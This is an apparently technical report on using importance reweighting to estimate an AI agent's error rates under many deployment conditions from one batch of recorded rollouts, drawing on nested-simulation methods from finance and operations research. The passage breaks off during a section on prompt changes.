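# Estimating an agent's outcomes under many deployment conditions by reweighting one batch of rollouts

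## The cost of testing an agent under many conditions, and the idea of reweighting

Importance reweighting is a statistical method for estimating how a system would perform under one set of conditions from records of its performance under another. Statisticians have used it for decades, usually under the name importance sampling. It suits systems whose behaviour or surroundings are partly random. These include learned agents, which are programs in which a trained model picks a series of actions to carry out a task. Examples include a language model that books travel through an airline's website and the controller of a self-driving car.

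People who test such an agent usually want to know how it would perform in several settings. Users may bring harder tasks than those in the test suite, an operator may rewrite the agent's instructions, or a search tool may start timing out. Each of these hypothetical settings is a deployment condition. A rollout is one complete recorded run of the agent, from the starting task to the outcome. The outcome is the run's score, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average outcome under a condition is the mean score over all the rollouts that the condition could produce, weighted by their probabilities. With this scoring, the average is the error rate.

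The straightforward way to estimate an agent's average outcome under a condition is direct evaluation, which means running the agent n times under that condition and averaging the scores. Its only drawback is the number of rollouts it needs, which is K × n for K conditions.

### What the rollouts cost

Agent rollouts are expensive mostly because they are long. Each step takes at least one call to the model, and a single task can take dozens of steps. At June 2026 prices listed in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one pass of one agent over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, cost $715 to $935, depending on the model. A pass over a sister benchmark with longer rollouts cost up to $2,270. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or a little under $2 each, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming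 the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Some runs also cost far more than is typical. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on a selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, but a single run on just one of them, the general-assistant test GAIA, cost as much as $2,829.

Someone then has to grade the work. A program can grade some tasks, but others need a professional. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI models' work with human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They took three samples per task from each model and gave each sample to three graders. A comparison took over an hour on average, so the 1,980 comparisons for each model took about one working year of expert time. An automated grader was cheaper and agreed with the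 experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, evaluators had at most 20 minutes to judge an agent's work against a human's. The agents of 2025 made errors that were quick to spot, and the benchmark's developers expected grading to take longer as the work improved.

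Each of these costs covers only one condition, and evaluators increasingly want to test several. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times unchanged. They also tested five paraphrases of each instruction, re-ran the tasks with random faults in the agent's tools, and tried altered data formats. They call for benchmarks that let experimenters set the fault probability to mirror real-world shifts, though their own experiment used a single value, 0.2. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) covers six fault probabilities, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1.

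Testing an agent under many conditions often leaves few rollouts for each one. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) crossed two fault levels with three levels of rewording. With 20 tasks, two agent designs and two runs of each, that made 480 rollouts per model. A further experiment compared types of fault on 80 rollouts each, and Gupta singles out rate limiting (a service refusing requests that come too fast) as the most harmful, with a pass rate 2.5 percentage points below that for a mixture of faults. But at pass rates around 90%, 80 independent rollouts give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of more than 3 points. The ranking may be right, but 80 rollouts per fault type are too few to establish it.

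The total cost of testing is the cost of one rollout times n, the number of rollouts per condition, times K, the number of conditions. An evaluator can try to reduce any of the three. Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of a rollout by training classifiers to stop a run once its outcome has become predictable, which saves 13% to 26% of the steps. Ndzomga reduces n by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. However, the shortened tests preserve the ranking of agents much better than their scores, and an evaluator needs the score to know the error rate under a given condition. Reweighting aims to reduce K, which neither method changes.

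### The identity

Let p(x) be the probability of rollout x under the target condition, the one whose average outcome the evaluator wants. Let q(x) be its probability under the sampling distribution, the one from which the recorded batch came. Write f(x) for the outcome. Now multiply and divide by q(x):

average outcome under the target = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

The expression on the right is an average under q, only now of the outcome times a ratio. That ratio, w(x) = p(x) / q(x), is the weight of the rollout, or its likelihood ratio. So the evaluator can take rollouts from the sampling distribution, multiply each score by its weight, and average. The result is an unbiased estimate for a condition in which nobody has run the agent. (For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum.)

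Feng and Song (2020), in *Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method*, apply the identity to computer simulations whose conditions are parameter settings. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states it for whole trajectories of an agent and traces that use to a 2000 paper by Precup, Sutton and Singh. In reinforcement learning, estimating how one decision rule would do from records made by another is called off-policy evaluation.

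The division makes sense only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is, so anything that can happen under the target distribution must also be possible under the sampling distribution. The sampling distribution can also produce rollouts that the target cannot, because these get a weight of 0. Feng and Song also assume that the outcome function is the same in every condition. For an agent, this means that a given record would get the same grade whichever condition produced it.

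### A tool that fails more often

Suppose an agent calls a tool once per run. The call fails in 10% of test runs, and the evaluator expects it to fail in 30% of runs in deployment. The agent makes an error in 2% of runs where the tool works and 20% of runs where it fails. Only the tool's failure rate changes between the test and deployment, and these two error rates stay the same.

The true error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% in the test and 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4% in deployment. The evaluator doesn't know the 2% and the 20%, but has a batch of 1,000 test rollouts and the two tool-failure rates, which are enough to compute the weights. A run with a working tool gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.778, and a run with a failed tool gets 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Everything else in the rollout is equally probable in both settings, so it cancels from the ratio.

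A typical batch contains 900 runs with a working tool, 18 of which had errors, and 100 runs with a failed tool, 20 of which had errors. The unweighted total is 38 errors in 1,000 runs. The weighted total is 18 × 0.778 + 20 × 3 = 74 errors in 1,000, so the evaluator can estimate a deployment error rate of 7.4% without any new runs.

In a real batch, the number of tool failures will rarely match the expected number exactly. Suppose the tool failed in 120 runs instead of 100, with 24 errors among those runs and 18 among the other 880. The weighted count is now 86 errors, and dividing by 1,000 gives 8.6%. But the weights add up to 1,044, because the batch has more tool failures than expected and those runs have larger weights. A self-normalised estimate corrects for this by rescaling the weights so that they average one. Here that means dividing by 1,044 instead of 1,000, which gives 8.2%. The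 rescaling introduces a slight bias and usually reduces the variance. In this example, the bias is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, by a formula that Feng and Song give for large batches.

Rescaling can also hide the fact that the batch lacks part of what happens in deployment. If the tool had never failed in the test, every recorded run would have a weight of 0.7, and the plain weighted estimate would be about 1.4%. The average weight of 0.7 would be a clear sign that 30% of what happens in deployment is missing from the batch. The self-normalised estimate would rescale every weight to 1, which removes that sign, and would give 2%, while the true value is still 7.4%. An evaluator should therefore check the average weight before rescaling.

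### How many rollouts the batch is worth

Reweighting reduces precision. A fresh batch of 1,000 deployment rollouts would contain about 300 tool failures. The recorded batch contains about 100, and counting each of them three times gives less information than 300 separate failures would. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is roughly the number of fresh rollouts from the target condition that would be as informative as the weighted batch. The usual approximation divides the batch size by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.778² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.444, so the 1,000 recorded rollouts are about as informative as 692 fresh ones.

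The same arithmetic can reweight this batch to other failure rates, though perhaps not equally well. The table shows 1,000 rollouts from the test, which had a failure rate of 10%, reweighted to six rates from 0 to 50%.

| Failure rate in deployment | True error rate | Weight if tool works | Weight if tool fails | Effective sample size, usual approximation | Effective sample size, counting outcomes |
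|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 1.111 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.889 | 2 | 900 | 607 |
| 30% | 7.4% | 0.778 | 3 | 692 | 402 |
| 40% | 9.2% | 0.667 | 4 | 500 | 294 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 0.556 | 5 | 360 | 229 |

Testing each condition directly with 1,000 rollouts would have taken 6,000 rollouts in total. Reweighted estimates become less precise as the target condition moves away from the test condition, because the test produces fewer of the rollouts that are typical of the target.

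The last two columns differ considerably because the usual approximation uses only the weights, while the final column also accounts for the outcomes. The final column comes from Feng and Song's large-batch formula for the variance of the self-normalised estimate. At a failure rate of 30%, the formula gives the equivalent of about 402 fresh rollouts, compared with 692 from the approximation. The formula's figure is lower because errors and large weights occur in the same runs, so the estimate depends heavily on very few runs. In the typical batch, 20 rollouts account for 60 of the 74 weighted errors. The estimate's standard error is 1.3 percentage points, against 0.8 for 1,000 fresh rollouts.

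Statisticians have long criticized the approximation. Feng and Song repeat Liu's warning that it can be substantially off, although Liu, who published a more detailed derivation in 1996, still recommends it as a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) are more critical in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, arguing that the derivation relies on so many assumptions that the result is hard to defend even as an approximation. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) says that leaving out the outcome may introduce a substantial error, but recommends the measure when many different outcomes are of interest, because one number serves for all of them. The measure also needs no grades, so an evaluator can often compute it before running anything, which makes it a reasonable first screen. If a decision depends on one particular outcome, the evaluator should compute the standard error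 from the weighted outcomes.

### One identity, two uses

Most textbook treatments of importance sampling have a different purpose, which is to choose, before anything is run, the sampling distribution that estimates a single average with the smallest error. Suppose the evaluator in the example cares only about deployment with a 30% failure rate. The best test makes the tool fail in about 55% of runs, because runs with a failed tool contribute most of the uncertainty. By the same variance formula, 1,000 such rollouts, reweighted, estimate the average as precisely as about 1,286 fresh ones from deployment itself. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling done well can turn an intractable problem into an easy one, but that it can also give infinite variance.

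The other purpose is reuse, which means estimating as many averages as possible from runs that already exist or from one batch the evaluator is about to make. Feng and Song describe the two methods as "mathematically identical" but different in their goals. The goal affects which runs to make. The batch with a 55% failure rate is excellent for the condition it was built for and mediocre elsewhere. For a tool that never fails, it is worth 450 rollouts, half of what the ordinary test batch is worth. A batch that has to serve many conditions must do tolerably well for all of them, which generally means giving up the best result for any one. Reuse is also useful in nested simulation, where an outer loop draws scenarios and an inner loop estimates the average outcome in each.

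Hugging Face argues for a simpler kind of reuse, in which laboratories publish their recorded runs so that others need not pay for the same evaluation again. These archives could also be used for reweighting if they let a reader calculate how much more or less probable each rollout would have been under the new condition. For one tool with one known failure rate, this takes a single division. It is harder for an agent that takes dozens of steps, because the weights can multiply from step to step and a change in the agent's instructions may alter the probability of every action. Reweighting can therefore replace fresh rollouts only for changes of condition where an evaluator can compute the weights and still have enough effective rollouts left.

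## Simulation studies in finance and operations research: one set of paths for a thousand scenarios

Banks and insurers had to estimate outcomes under many conditions long before anyone tested language-model agents. For example, a bank that trades options, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the future price of a share, wants to know how much it could lose over the next month. The loss depends on the state of the market a month from now. For each possible state, the bank has to simulate prices from then until the options expire to estimate what they would be worth. Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011) analyse this form of nested simulation in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*. Each possible state of the market is called a scenario and corresponds to a deployment condition. Each simulated course of prices from that state to expiry is called an inner path and corresponds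 to a rollout.

The bank then reduces the losses in all the scenarios to a single number, such as the probability of losing more than a set amount. An evaluator might similarly want the share of deployment conditions in which an agent's error rate exceeds 5%.

### Why the standard method is slow

The standard method draws K scenarios and simulates n separate paths in each, so the budget is B = K × n paths. With few scenarios, the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. The variance from drawing scenarios shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

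Using few paths per scenario causes a bias. Each scenario's estimated loss is its true loss plus noise, so the estimated losses are more spread out than the true ones. If large losses are rare, the noise usually moves more scenarios above the large-loss threshold than below it, and the estimated probability of a large loss is too high on average. Drawing more scenarios does not reduce this bias, but increasing the number of paths per scenario, n, shrinks it in proportion to 1/n.

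The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, or roughly

a / K + b / n²

for constants a and b that depend on the portfolio. Substituting K = B / n and minimising gives n proportional to B^(1/3) and K proportional to B^(2/3). The mean squared error then falls as B^(−2/3), a result that Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, credit to several earlier papers. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many paths, whereas for an ordinary average it takes 100 times as many.

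### One batch of paths for every scenario

The standard method uses each path only for the scenario in which it started. Zhang and colleagues use every path for every scenario. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw K scenarios, each of which is a possible course of the market up to the date of interest.
2. Separately, simulate one batch of B later paths from a single sampling distribution.
3. For each pair of a scenario and a path, compute the weight, with the scenario as the target condition. The average of the weighted payoffs gives the estimated loss in that scenario.
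4. Turn the K estimated losses into the risk number, exactly as in the standard method.

With 1,000 scenarios and a batch of 1,000 paths, the bank simulates 1,000 paths instead of a million. It must still compute a million weights, but each one is simple. Zhang and colleagues' price model is Markovian, which means that later prices depend on earlier ones only through the current price. A scenario therefore directly affects only the first price after the date of interest. Each later move has the same density under the scenario and the sampling distribution, so these densities cancel in the weight. For one share, the weight is a ratio of two one-dimensional densities, however long the path. In the tests, that first price is sampled from its overall distribution at that date, which is in effect a blend of all the scenarios.

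Each scenario's estimate is unbiased, with variance proportional to 1/B. Turning the estimates into a risk number still introduces a bias, but that bias is now also proportional to 1/B because every scenario uses the whole batch. The mean squared error is of order 1/K + 1/B, so if K grows in proportion to B, it falls as 1/B, the same rate as for an ordinary average.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten barrier options, which pay nothing if the share price crosses a set level. They compared the estimates with a benchmark from a billion scenarios and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. For the probability of a large loss, the typical error was 44% of the true value with 1,000 paths, 14% with 10,000 and 4% with 100,000. This matches the theory, in which the error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase in paths.

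The 1/B rate accounts only for the number of simulated paths. With K equal to B, the number of weights grows as B², so the largest test involved ten billion of them. If computing a weight took as long as simulating a path, the method would eventually be slower than the standard one at the same accuracy. The method is worth using when runs take a lot of computation and weights take little, and agent rollouts certainly meet the first requirement.

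### Errors that move together

Sharing one batch correlates the errors in the scenarios' estimates. If the batch happens to contain too many paths with falling prices, the estimates for all the scenarios will be off together. Feng and Li (2021), in *Sample Recycling Method*, analyze the simplest case, where the bank wants only the average loss over all scenarios. In the standard method, the errors of different scenarios are independent and partly cancel, so adding scenarios reduces the variance caused by the inner paths. With shared paths, the errors tend to have the same sign, and the variance depends on the size of the batch no matter how many scenarios the bank adds.

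Ordinary formulas for a confidence interval assume independent errors, so they would give intervals that are too narrow. Zhang and colleagues solve this by treating each path as a single unit. They calculate how much each path contributes to the final risk number through all the scenarios combined, and then measure how much these contributions vary from path to path. The variance of the result is approximately

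(variance between scenarios) / K + (variance between paths' total contributions) / B

Because the sum across scenarios is taken first, the second term already includes the correlations. The bank can compute both terms from one run. In the barrier-option test, nominal 90% intervals for the three risk measures contained the true value in 88% to 91% of repetitions with batches of 100,000 paths. With 1,000 paths, coverage for the probability of a large loss was only 80.5%, so intervals from small batches deserve some caution. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed list of conditions can drop the first term.

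Correlated errors are an advantage when comparing conditions. Take the example from the previous section, in which an agent's tool fails in 10% of 1,000 test runs, and suppose the evaluator wants to know how much the agent's error rate would rise if tool failures went from 20% to 30%. The true answer is 1.8 percentage points. Reweighting the one batch to both failure rates and subtracting gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. Running 2,000 new rollouts, 1,000 under each condition, would give a standard error of about 1.1 points. The reweighted estimates are more precise because both use the same runs, so most of the chance error cancels in the subtraction.

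### Relatives of the method, and weights estimated from counts

The idea of reusing runs in this way predates its use in portfolio risk. Beckman and McKay wrote in 1987 about estimating results under different distributions from the same simulation. Broadie and Glasserman's stochastic mesh, published in 2004, applies likelihood ratios to American options, which the holder can exercise at any time up to expiry. Pricing one requires finding the value of continuing to hold it at each date and price. The mesh estimates this value from all the simulated prices at the next date, weighted by how likely each one is given the current price. Zhang and colleagues call the mesh mathematically similar to their own procedure, although it solves a different problem.

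Green simulation, a term coined by Feng and Staum in 2015, is for experiments repeated as conditions change. Each time, the experimenter reuses the output of all earlier runs by reweighting it. The denominator of each weight is a mixture of the distributions those runs sampled from.

Feng and Li (Runhuan Feng, not the Ben Feng who worked on the other papers here) use a simpler scheme. They sort the scenarios into blocks, simulate paths from one reference scenario in each block, and reweight these paths for the other scenarios in the block. The blocks have to be narrow. In one of their tests, the payoff depends on the average price along the path, and the simulation moves in steps of 1/624 of a year, in which the price typically changes by only 0.8%. The mean squared weight is therefore about 5 for a scenario whose starting price is 1% above the reference, but about 830,000 for one 3% above,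 so paths from one block are useless for scenarios two or three blocks away.

The scheme works well with enough blocks. On a portfolio of three barrier options, 1,000 repetitions of the standard method took 2,837 seconds and had a mean squared error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Recycling from ten reference scenarios took 85 seconds and had an error of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. In further runs, the error was 26 times larger with two reference scenarios than with eight, while the running time was only 8% shorter. Most of the remaining time is spent computing weights. For five reference scenarios, Feng and Li attribute 11 seconds to simulating the paths and 68 seconds to computing the weights.

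Feng and Li also show how to estimate the weight by counting when nobody can write down the densities, for instance because the scenarios come from a vendor's software. In their illustration, they simulate the next price 1,000 times from a reference price of 99 and 1,000 times from a target price of 99.2. They divide the price range into five intervals that each contain 200 of the reference draws. The target draws fall into these intervals 122, 174, 184, 243 and 272 times, and dividing these counts by 200 gives estimated weights of 0.61, 0.87, 0.92, 1.22 and 1.36. This method requires new draws from every target scenario, but only of one short step rather than the whole path and its payoff. It is practical because the weight depends on a single number; if it depended on a dozen, most of the intervals would be empty.

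### Choosing where to simulate

Feng and Song choose the sampling distribution by optimisation for a given list of scenarios, whereas so far it has been chosen for convenience. A regulator or another department often supplies such a list. The journal version of their paper, *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2025), mentions General Motors, where several divisions have to use the same simulated set of consumer preferences. An evaluator with a fixed list of deployment conditions is in the same position.

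The method decides how many runs to make in each scenario before anyone makes a single one. Let E(i, j) be the mean squared weight when runs from scenario j estimate the average in scenario i. By the usual approximation, N(j) runs from scenario j are worth N(j) / E(i, j) fresh runs in scenario i. If the estimates from different sampling scenarios are pooled in proportion to their effective sample sizes, those sizes add up. The design problem is then:

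minimise Σⱼ N(j), subject to Σⱼ N(j) / E(i, j) ≥ N for every scenario i

Here each estimate should be as accurate as one from N fresh runs. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns N(j), so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It always has a solution, because making N runs in every scenario satisfies all the constraints. Multiplying N by ten multiplies every N(j) by ten.

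Paths simulated under one scenario are sometimes useless for estimating another. Suppose a simulated service time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. By a formula in Feng and Song's appendix, the mean squared weight is infinite when those paths are reweighted to any scenario with a mean of two minutes or more, even though every service time is possible in both. Reweighting from a mean of two minutes to a mean of one gives a mean squared weight of only 1.33. In the linear program, pairs with an infinite mean squared weight count for nothing, and the pooling leaves them out. Feng and Song criticise Zhang and colleagues' approach because a single unoptimised sampling distribution can leave some scenarios with a very large or infinite variance.

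Their main test is a straddle, a pair of options that pays off when the share price at expiry is far from a set level in either direction. The share costs $100 today and has an annual volatility of 30%, and the options expire in two years. The scenarios are 1,000 possible prices three months from now, and each estimate should be as precise as one from 1,000 fresh runs. The standard method would take a million runs. The linear program needs 2,148, about 1/460 as many, and starts them all at four prices near the ends of the range: $70.63, $71.01, $141.18 and $141.94.

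It is possible to check this budget by hand. In every scenario, the logarithm of the price at expiry has a normal distribution with a variance of 0.3² × 1.75 = 0.1575, since 1.75 years remain. Only its mean differs between scenarios. For two such distributions, the mean squared weight is exp(d² / 0.1575), where d is the difference between the logarithms of the two starting prices. From any of the four sampling prices to the middle of the range at $100, d is about 0.35 and the mean squared weight is about 2.15. The 2,148 runs are therefore worth 2,148 / 2.15, or about 1,000 fresh runs at $100, exactly as the design requires. (Feng and Song's printed formula for the mean squared weight leaves out the factor of 1.75, which would make the runs worth only about 565. Their formula for the weight itself includes it.)

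The same calculation explains why the runs are near the ends. The most extreme of the 1,000 scenarios have prices of about $62 and $158, and their estimates are also about as accurate as 1,000 fresh runs would give, with nearly all of the information coming from runs at the closer end. If all the runs started at $100, the scenario at $62 would have a mean squared weight of about 4, so the same accuracy would require about 4,000 runs. The number of runs needed depends on how widely the scenarios are spread, and hardly at all on how many there are. To make each estimate as accurate as n fresh runs would, the design needs about 2.0n runs for 512 scenarios and about 2.3n for 4,096, because the finer list reaches slightly further into the extremes.

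Feng and Song then compared the mean squared errors of four risk measures. The table shows their results for 4,096 scenarios. The first three methods use the same number of runs, roughly 9,500, while the full standard design uses 4,096 runs in each of the 4,096 scenarios, or 16.8 million in total.

| Mean squared error of | Pooled design | Standard method, same budget | Regression, same budget | Full standard design |
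|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of the loss | 0.52 | 58.3 | 5.11 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a loss above 49 (× 10⁻⁶) | 2.28 | 759 | 18.9 | 0.252 |
| Average excess over 49 (× 10⁻⁵) | 8.36 | 3,240 | 154 | 1.41 |
| Average squared distance from 49 | 0.021 | 7.13 | 0.52 | 0.012 |

At equal simulation budgets, the pooled design's error is 8 to 25 times smaller than that of regression and at least 100 times smaller than that of the standard method. For the percentile and the probability of a large loss, its error is about nine times larger than that of the design that uses about 1,760 times as much simulation, compared with four to six times larger in the test with 512 scenarios. This gap arises because the pooled design's errors are correlated across scenarios. The design guarantees the precision of each scenario's estimate, but a summary over many scenarios also benefits from independent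 errors, which a shared batch cannot provide.

The second test comes from operations research. A seller stocks ten products without knowing their average demand, and wants a range for the expected profit. The scenarios are 1,000 sets of ten average demands, all plausible given past sales. The pooled design needed 1,471 runs on average, against a million for the full standard design. Its 90% intervals contained 88.7% of the possible expected profits and had an average width of 81.2. Intervals calculated from the exact formula contained 89.8% and had a width of 81.3. With the same number of runs as the pooled design, the standard method gave intervals that were three times as wide and contained practically all the possible expected profits, because noise added extra spread. Regression gave a width of 120. The variance of the pooled estimates was on average 21% higher than the design's target,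 and 36% higher at worst, because the effective sample size is only an approximation.

Reweighting could handle ten unknown quantities because the seller already had 55 to 100 past observations of each product, so the plausible scenarios were close together. For Poisson demand, which Feng and Song assume, the mean squared weight is the exponential of a sum over products. Each product's term is the squared difference in average demand between the target and sampling scenarios, divided by the average demand in the sampling scenario. If the runs are sampled at the centre of the plausible range, this exponent is about 0.4 for the furthest of the 1,000 scenarios. The mean squared weight is then e^0.4, or about 1.5, which accounts for the budget of roughly 1,500 runs. With a tenth of the sales data, the exponent would be about 4, and it would take about 50 runs from the centre to give as much information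 about the furthest scenario as one fresh run there.

### Other ways to share runs

Reweighting has several alternatives, most of which fit a curve. They make runs in various scenarios, model the average outcome as a function of the scenario's parameters, and use the fitted model to estimate the average outcome in each scenario. These methods don't require the probability of a run, but they assume a shape for the curve.

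Regression fits a sum of chosen functions, such as powers of the share price. Its mean squared error falls almost as fast as 1/B at first, but then levels off at a bias that depends on how well those functions describe the true curve. Stochastic kriging fits a smooth random surface and requires a choice of covariance function. Zhang and colleagues note that it can be numerically unstable. Kernel smoothing averages the outcomes of nearby scenarios. Its mean squared error falls as 1/B if a scenario has one or two parameters, but as B^(−4/(d+2)) for a larger number d, which is slower than the standard method when d is more than four. According to Feng and Song, the error of kernel ridge regression falls at a rate between B^(−2/3) and 1/B, depending on how smooth the curve is.

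Other methods use the inner runs more efficiently without fitting a curve. Broadie and colleagues add runs to scenarios whose estimated loss is close to the threshold, where noise could put the estimate on the wrong side. This improves the rate to almost B^(−4/5). Giles and Haji-Ali extended the idea in 2019 with multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines many rough estimates that need little computation with a few corrections that need much more. Bayesian quadrature models the outcome as a smooth function of the random inputs and integrates the model, which can save many runs if the function is smooth and has few inputs.

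Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with regression, using 240 options on 60 shares. The table gives the typical error in the average loss beyond a threshold, as a percentage of the true value. For the standard method, it shows the best result from the four budget splits they tried.

| Simulated paths | Standard method | Regression | Shared batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 127% | 638% | 29% |
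| 10,000 | 52% | 49% | 8.9% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The shared batch was more accurate at every budget, but its lead over regression narrowed from more than 20-fold to twofold. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need about 500 times the budget to match the shared batch's error in the last row.

Feng and Li's comparison is less even. On a portfolio of options on five shares, the mean squared error was 0.0057 for recycling and 5.3 for regression, but the regression fit 26 functions to only 50 sample scenarios. With 150 scenarios, its error fell to 0.038, although it then took 1,023 seconds, compared with 379 for recycling. In all these comparisons, the researchers proposing a reweighting method also chose the functions for the regression. The evidence for reweighting is strongest for small budgets and extreme scenarios, where there is little data for fitting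 a curve. Regression is a serious alternative when the budget is large and the curve is smooth, and it is the obvious choice when the weights are unavailable.

### What made reuse work

These studies benefit from conditions that an evaluator of agents may not have. The experimenters wrote the simulators, so they had a formula for the density of every random input. Feng and Song also assume that each run has the same number of random inputs. This excludes queues with a varying number of customers, and it would exclude most agents, whose rollouts differ in length. For such cases, Feng and Song recommend the weights for whole sample paths that they construct in a separate 2019 paper, *Efficient Input Uncertainty Quantification via Green Simulation Using Sample Path Likelihood Ratios*.

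The sampling distribution must still cover every run that a scenario can produce, but Zhang and colleagues no longer require a single outcome function. The payoff may depend on the scenario, as long as the experimenter can recalculate it from the recorded path. Likewise, an evaluator could grade the same rollout by a different standard for each condition, if the record contains enough information.

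The portfolio problems suit reweighting mainly because their scenarios differ only in the price at which a path begins. In Zhang and colleagues' barrier-option test, 188 simulated steps remain after the date of interest, but only the first affects the weight. If the scenarios differed in volatility instead, all 188 steps would affect it. Reweighting the paths from a volatility of 20% to 21% would give a mean squared weight of about 2.7. At 22% it would be about 70, and a batch of 100,000 reweighted paths would give estimates only about as precise as 1,400 paths simulated at 22%.

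## Theory: what changes between two deployment conditions, and what cancels

The cancellation that kept the barrier-option weights simple also determines which changes of condition an evaluator can study by reweighting an agent's rollouts.

A shop's customer-service assistant is a convenient example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants of this kind. Each run starts with a customer's request, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair. The assistant writes messages to the customer and calls tools that read or change the shop's database. Each tool is a fixed Python function, so the same call on the same database always returns the same response. A language model plays the customer from a short written brief, and its replies are random. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state and whether the assistant's messages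 contained the required information.

### Three parts of a rollout's probability

The probability of a rollout is a product of three parts:

p(rollout) = p(task) × ∏ₜ p(actionₜ | record so far) × ∏ₜ p(responseₜ | record so far, actionₜ)

The task is the customer's request and the state of the shop when the run starts. The actions are everything the assistant writes, including its tool calls. The responses are everything the tools and the customer send back. The formula only multiplies conditional probabilities in the order things happen, so it holds even if the assistant's next message depends on the whole conversation.

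The weight is this product under the target condition divided by the same product under the sampling distribution. Any part that has the same probabilities under both, given the same record, has a ratio of 1 and cancels. For example, if an assistant sometimes apologises after a failed tool call, a condition with more failures will produce more apologies. The assistant's part still cancels, as long as a given failure is equally likely to lead to an apology in both conditions.

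Peshkin and Shelton, in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, used this cancellation to compare decision rules for an agent that has no model of its surroundings. The agent cannot calculate the probability of a whole rollout, but it can calculate the ratio of the rollout's probabilities under two rules, because the surroundings' part is the same in both. This works even if the surroundings have a hidden state, such as a database the agent cannot see. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write out the same result for language-model agents. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, treat the opposite case, where the same agent moves to different surroundings and only the response ratios remain.

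The table applies this to four changes the shop might want to study. If several things change at once, the weight is the product of their ratios.

| What changes | What remains in the weight | Can the evaluator compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of customer requests | One factor per rollout | Yes, by counting requests |
| Behaviour of tools or customers | One factor per affected response | Yes for faults with set probabilities; real people have no known formula |
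| System prompt, memory or sampling temperature | One factor per token the assistant writes | Only with the model's log-probabilities |
| Standard for judging the same conversation | Nothing; every weight is 1 | No ratio needed, only new grades |

### A different mix of tasks

If only the mix of requests differs, the weight is p(task) / q(task). A forty-turn conversation gets the same weight as a four-turn one if both began with the same request. The retail half of τ-bench has 115 tasks, which count equally in the average score. A shop could measure each request type's share of its help desk traffic, divide it by that type's share of the test, and weight the recorded runs by the result.

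Real customers rarely write identical messages, so we have to count requests by category. This assumes that requests within a category are alike in the test and in deployment. If every return in the test involves one item and real returns often involve five, the estimate may be wrong even when the weight for returns is right. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer runs in each.

The evaluator has some choice about which features to include in the starting task. One τ-bench brief describes a customer who is in debt, sad and "very brief". This temperament can influence every reply, but if the test draws briefs at random, its frequency affects a rollout's probability only once, when the brief is drawn. The evaluator can then estimate results for a mix with more sad customers by reweighting each rollout by a single factor, so it helps to draw such features at random at the start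 of each run and record them.

### Tools and customers that respond differently

The earlier example had one tool call per run, with a failure rate of 10% in the test and 30% in deployment. If the assistant instead makes six calls in a run and each fails independently, every working call multiplies the weight by 0.778 and every failed call multiplies it by 3. The weight is about 0.22 for a run with no failures, 0.85 with one and 3.3 with two. If the tool is either down or working for the whole run, the weight is a single factor, 3 or 0.778, however many calls the assistant makes. The evaluator has to know which of these cases fits the real tool.

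These ratios are exact when the evaluator injects the faults and so knows their probabilities. They are harder to compute for a simulated customer, but it is still possible if the evaluator can get the log-probabilities of the language model that plays the customer. In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, the customer also has tools, 15 that read information and 15 that make changes, and the customer's tool calls add more factors to the ratio. For an agent that trades shares, price movements add factors in the same way.

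No known formula gives the probability of a real customer's reply or a live website's response. An evaluator who runs the simulator has each customer's brief on file and can calculate the probability of a reply given that brief. With transcripts of real people, that information is hidden, so the evaluator would also have to average over everything the customer might have had in mind.

### A different prompt, memory or temperature

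A new system prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged but changes the text the model conditions on, so every token the assistant writes can become more or less probable. The weight therefore has a factor for each of these tokens, and small changes compound. If each of 300 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the weight is about 20. Notes from earlier sessions have the same effect if the assistant reads them as part of its context.

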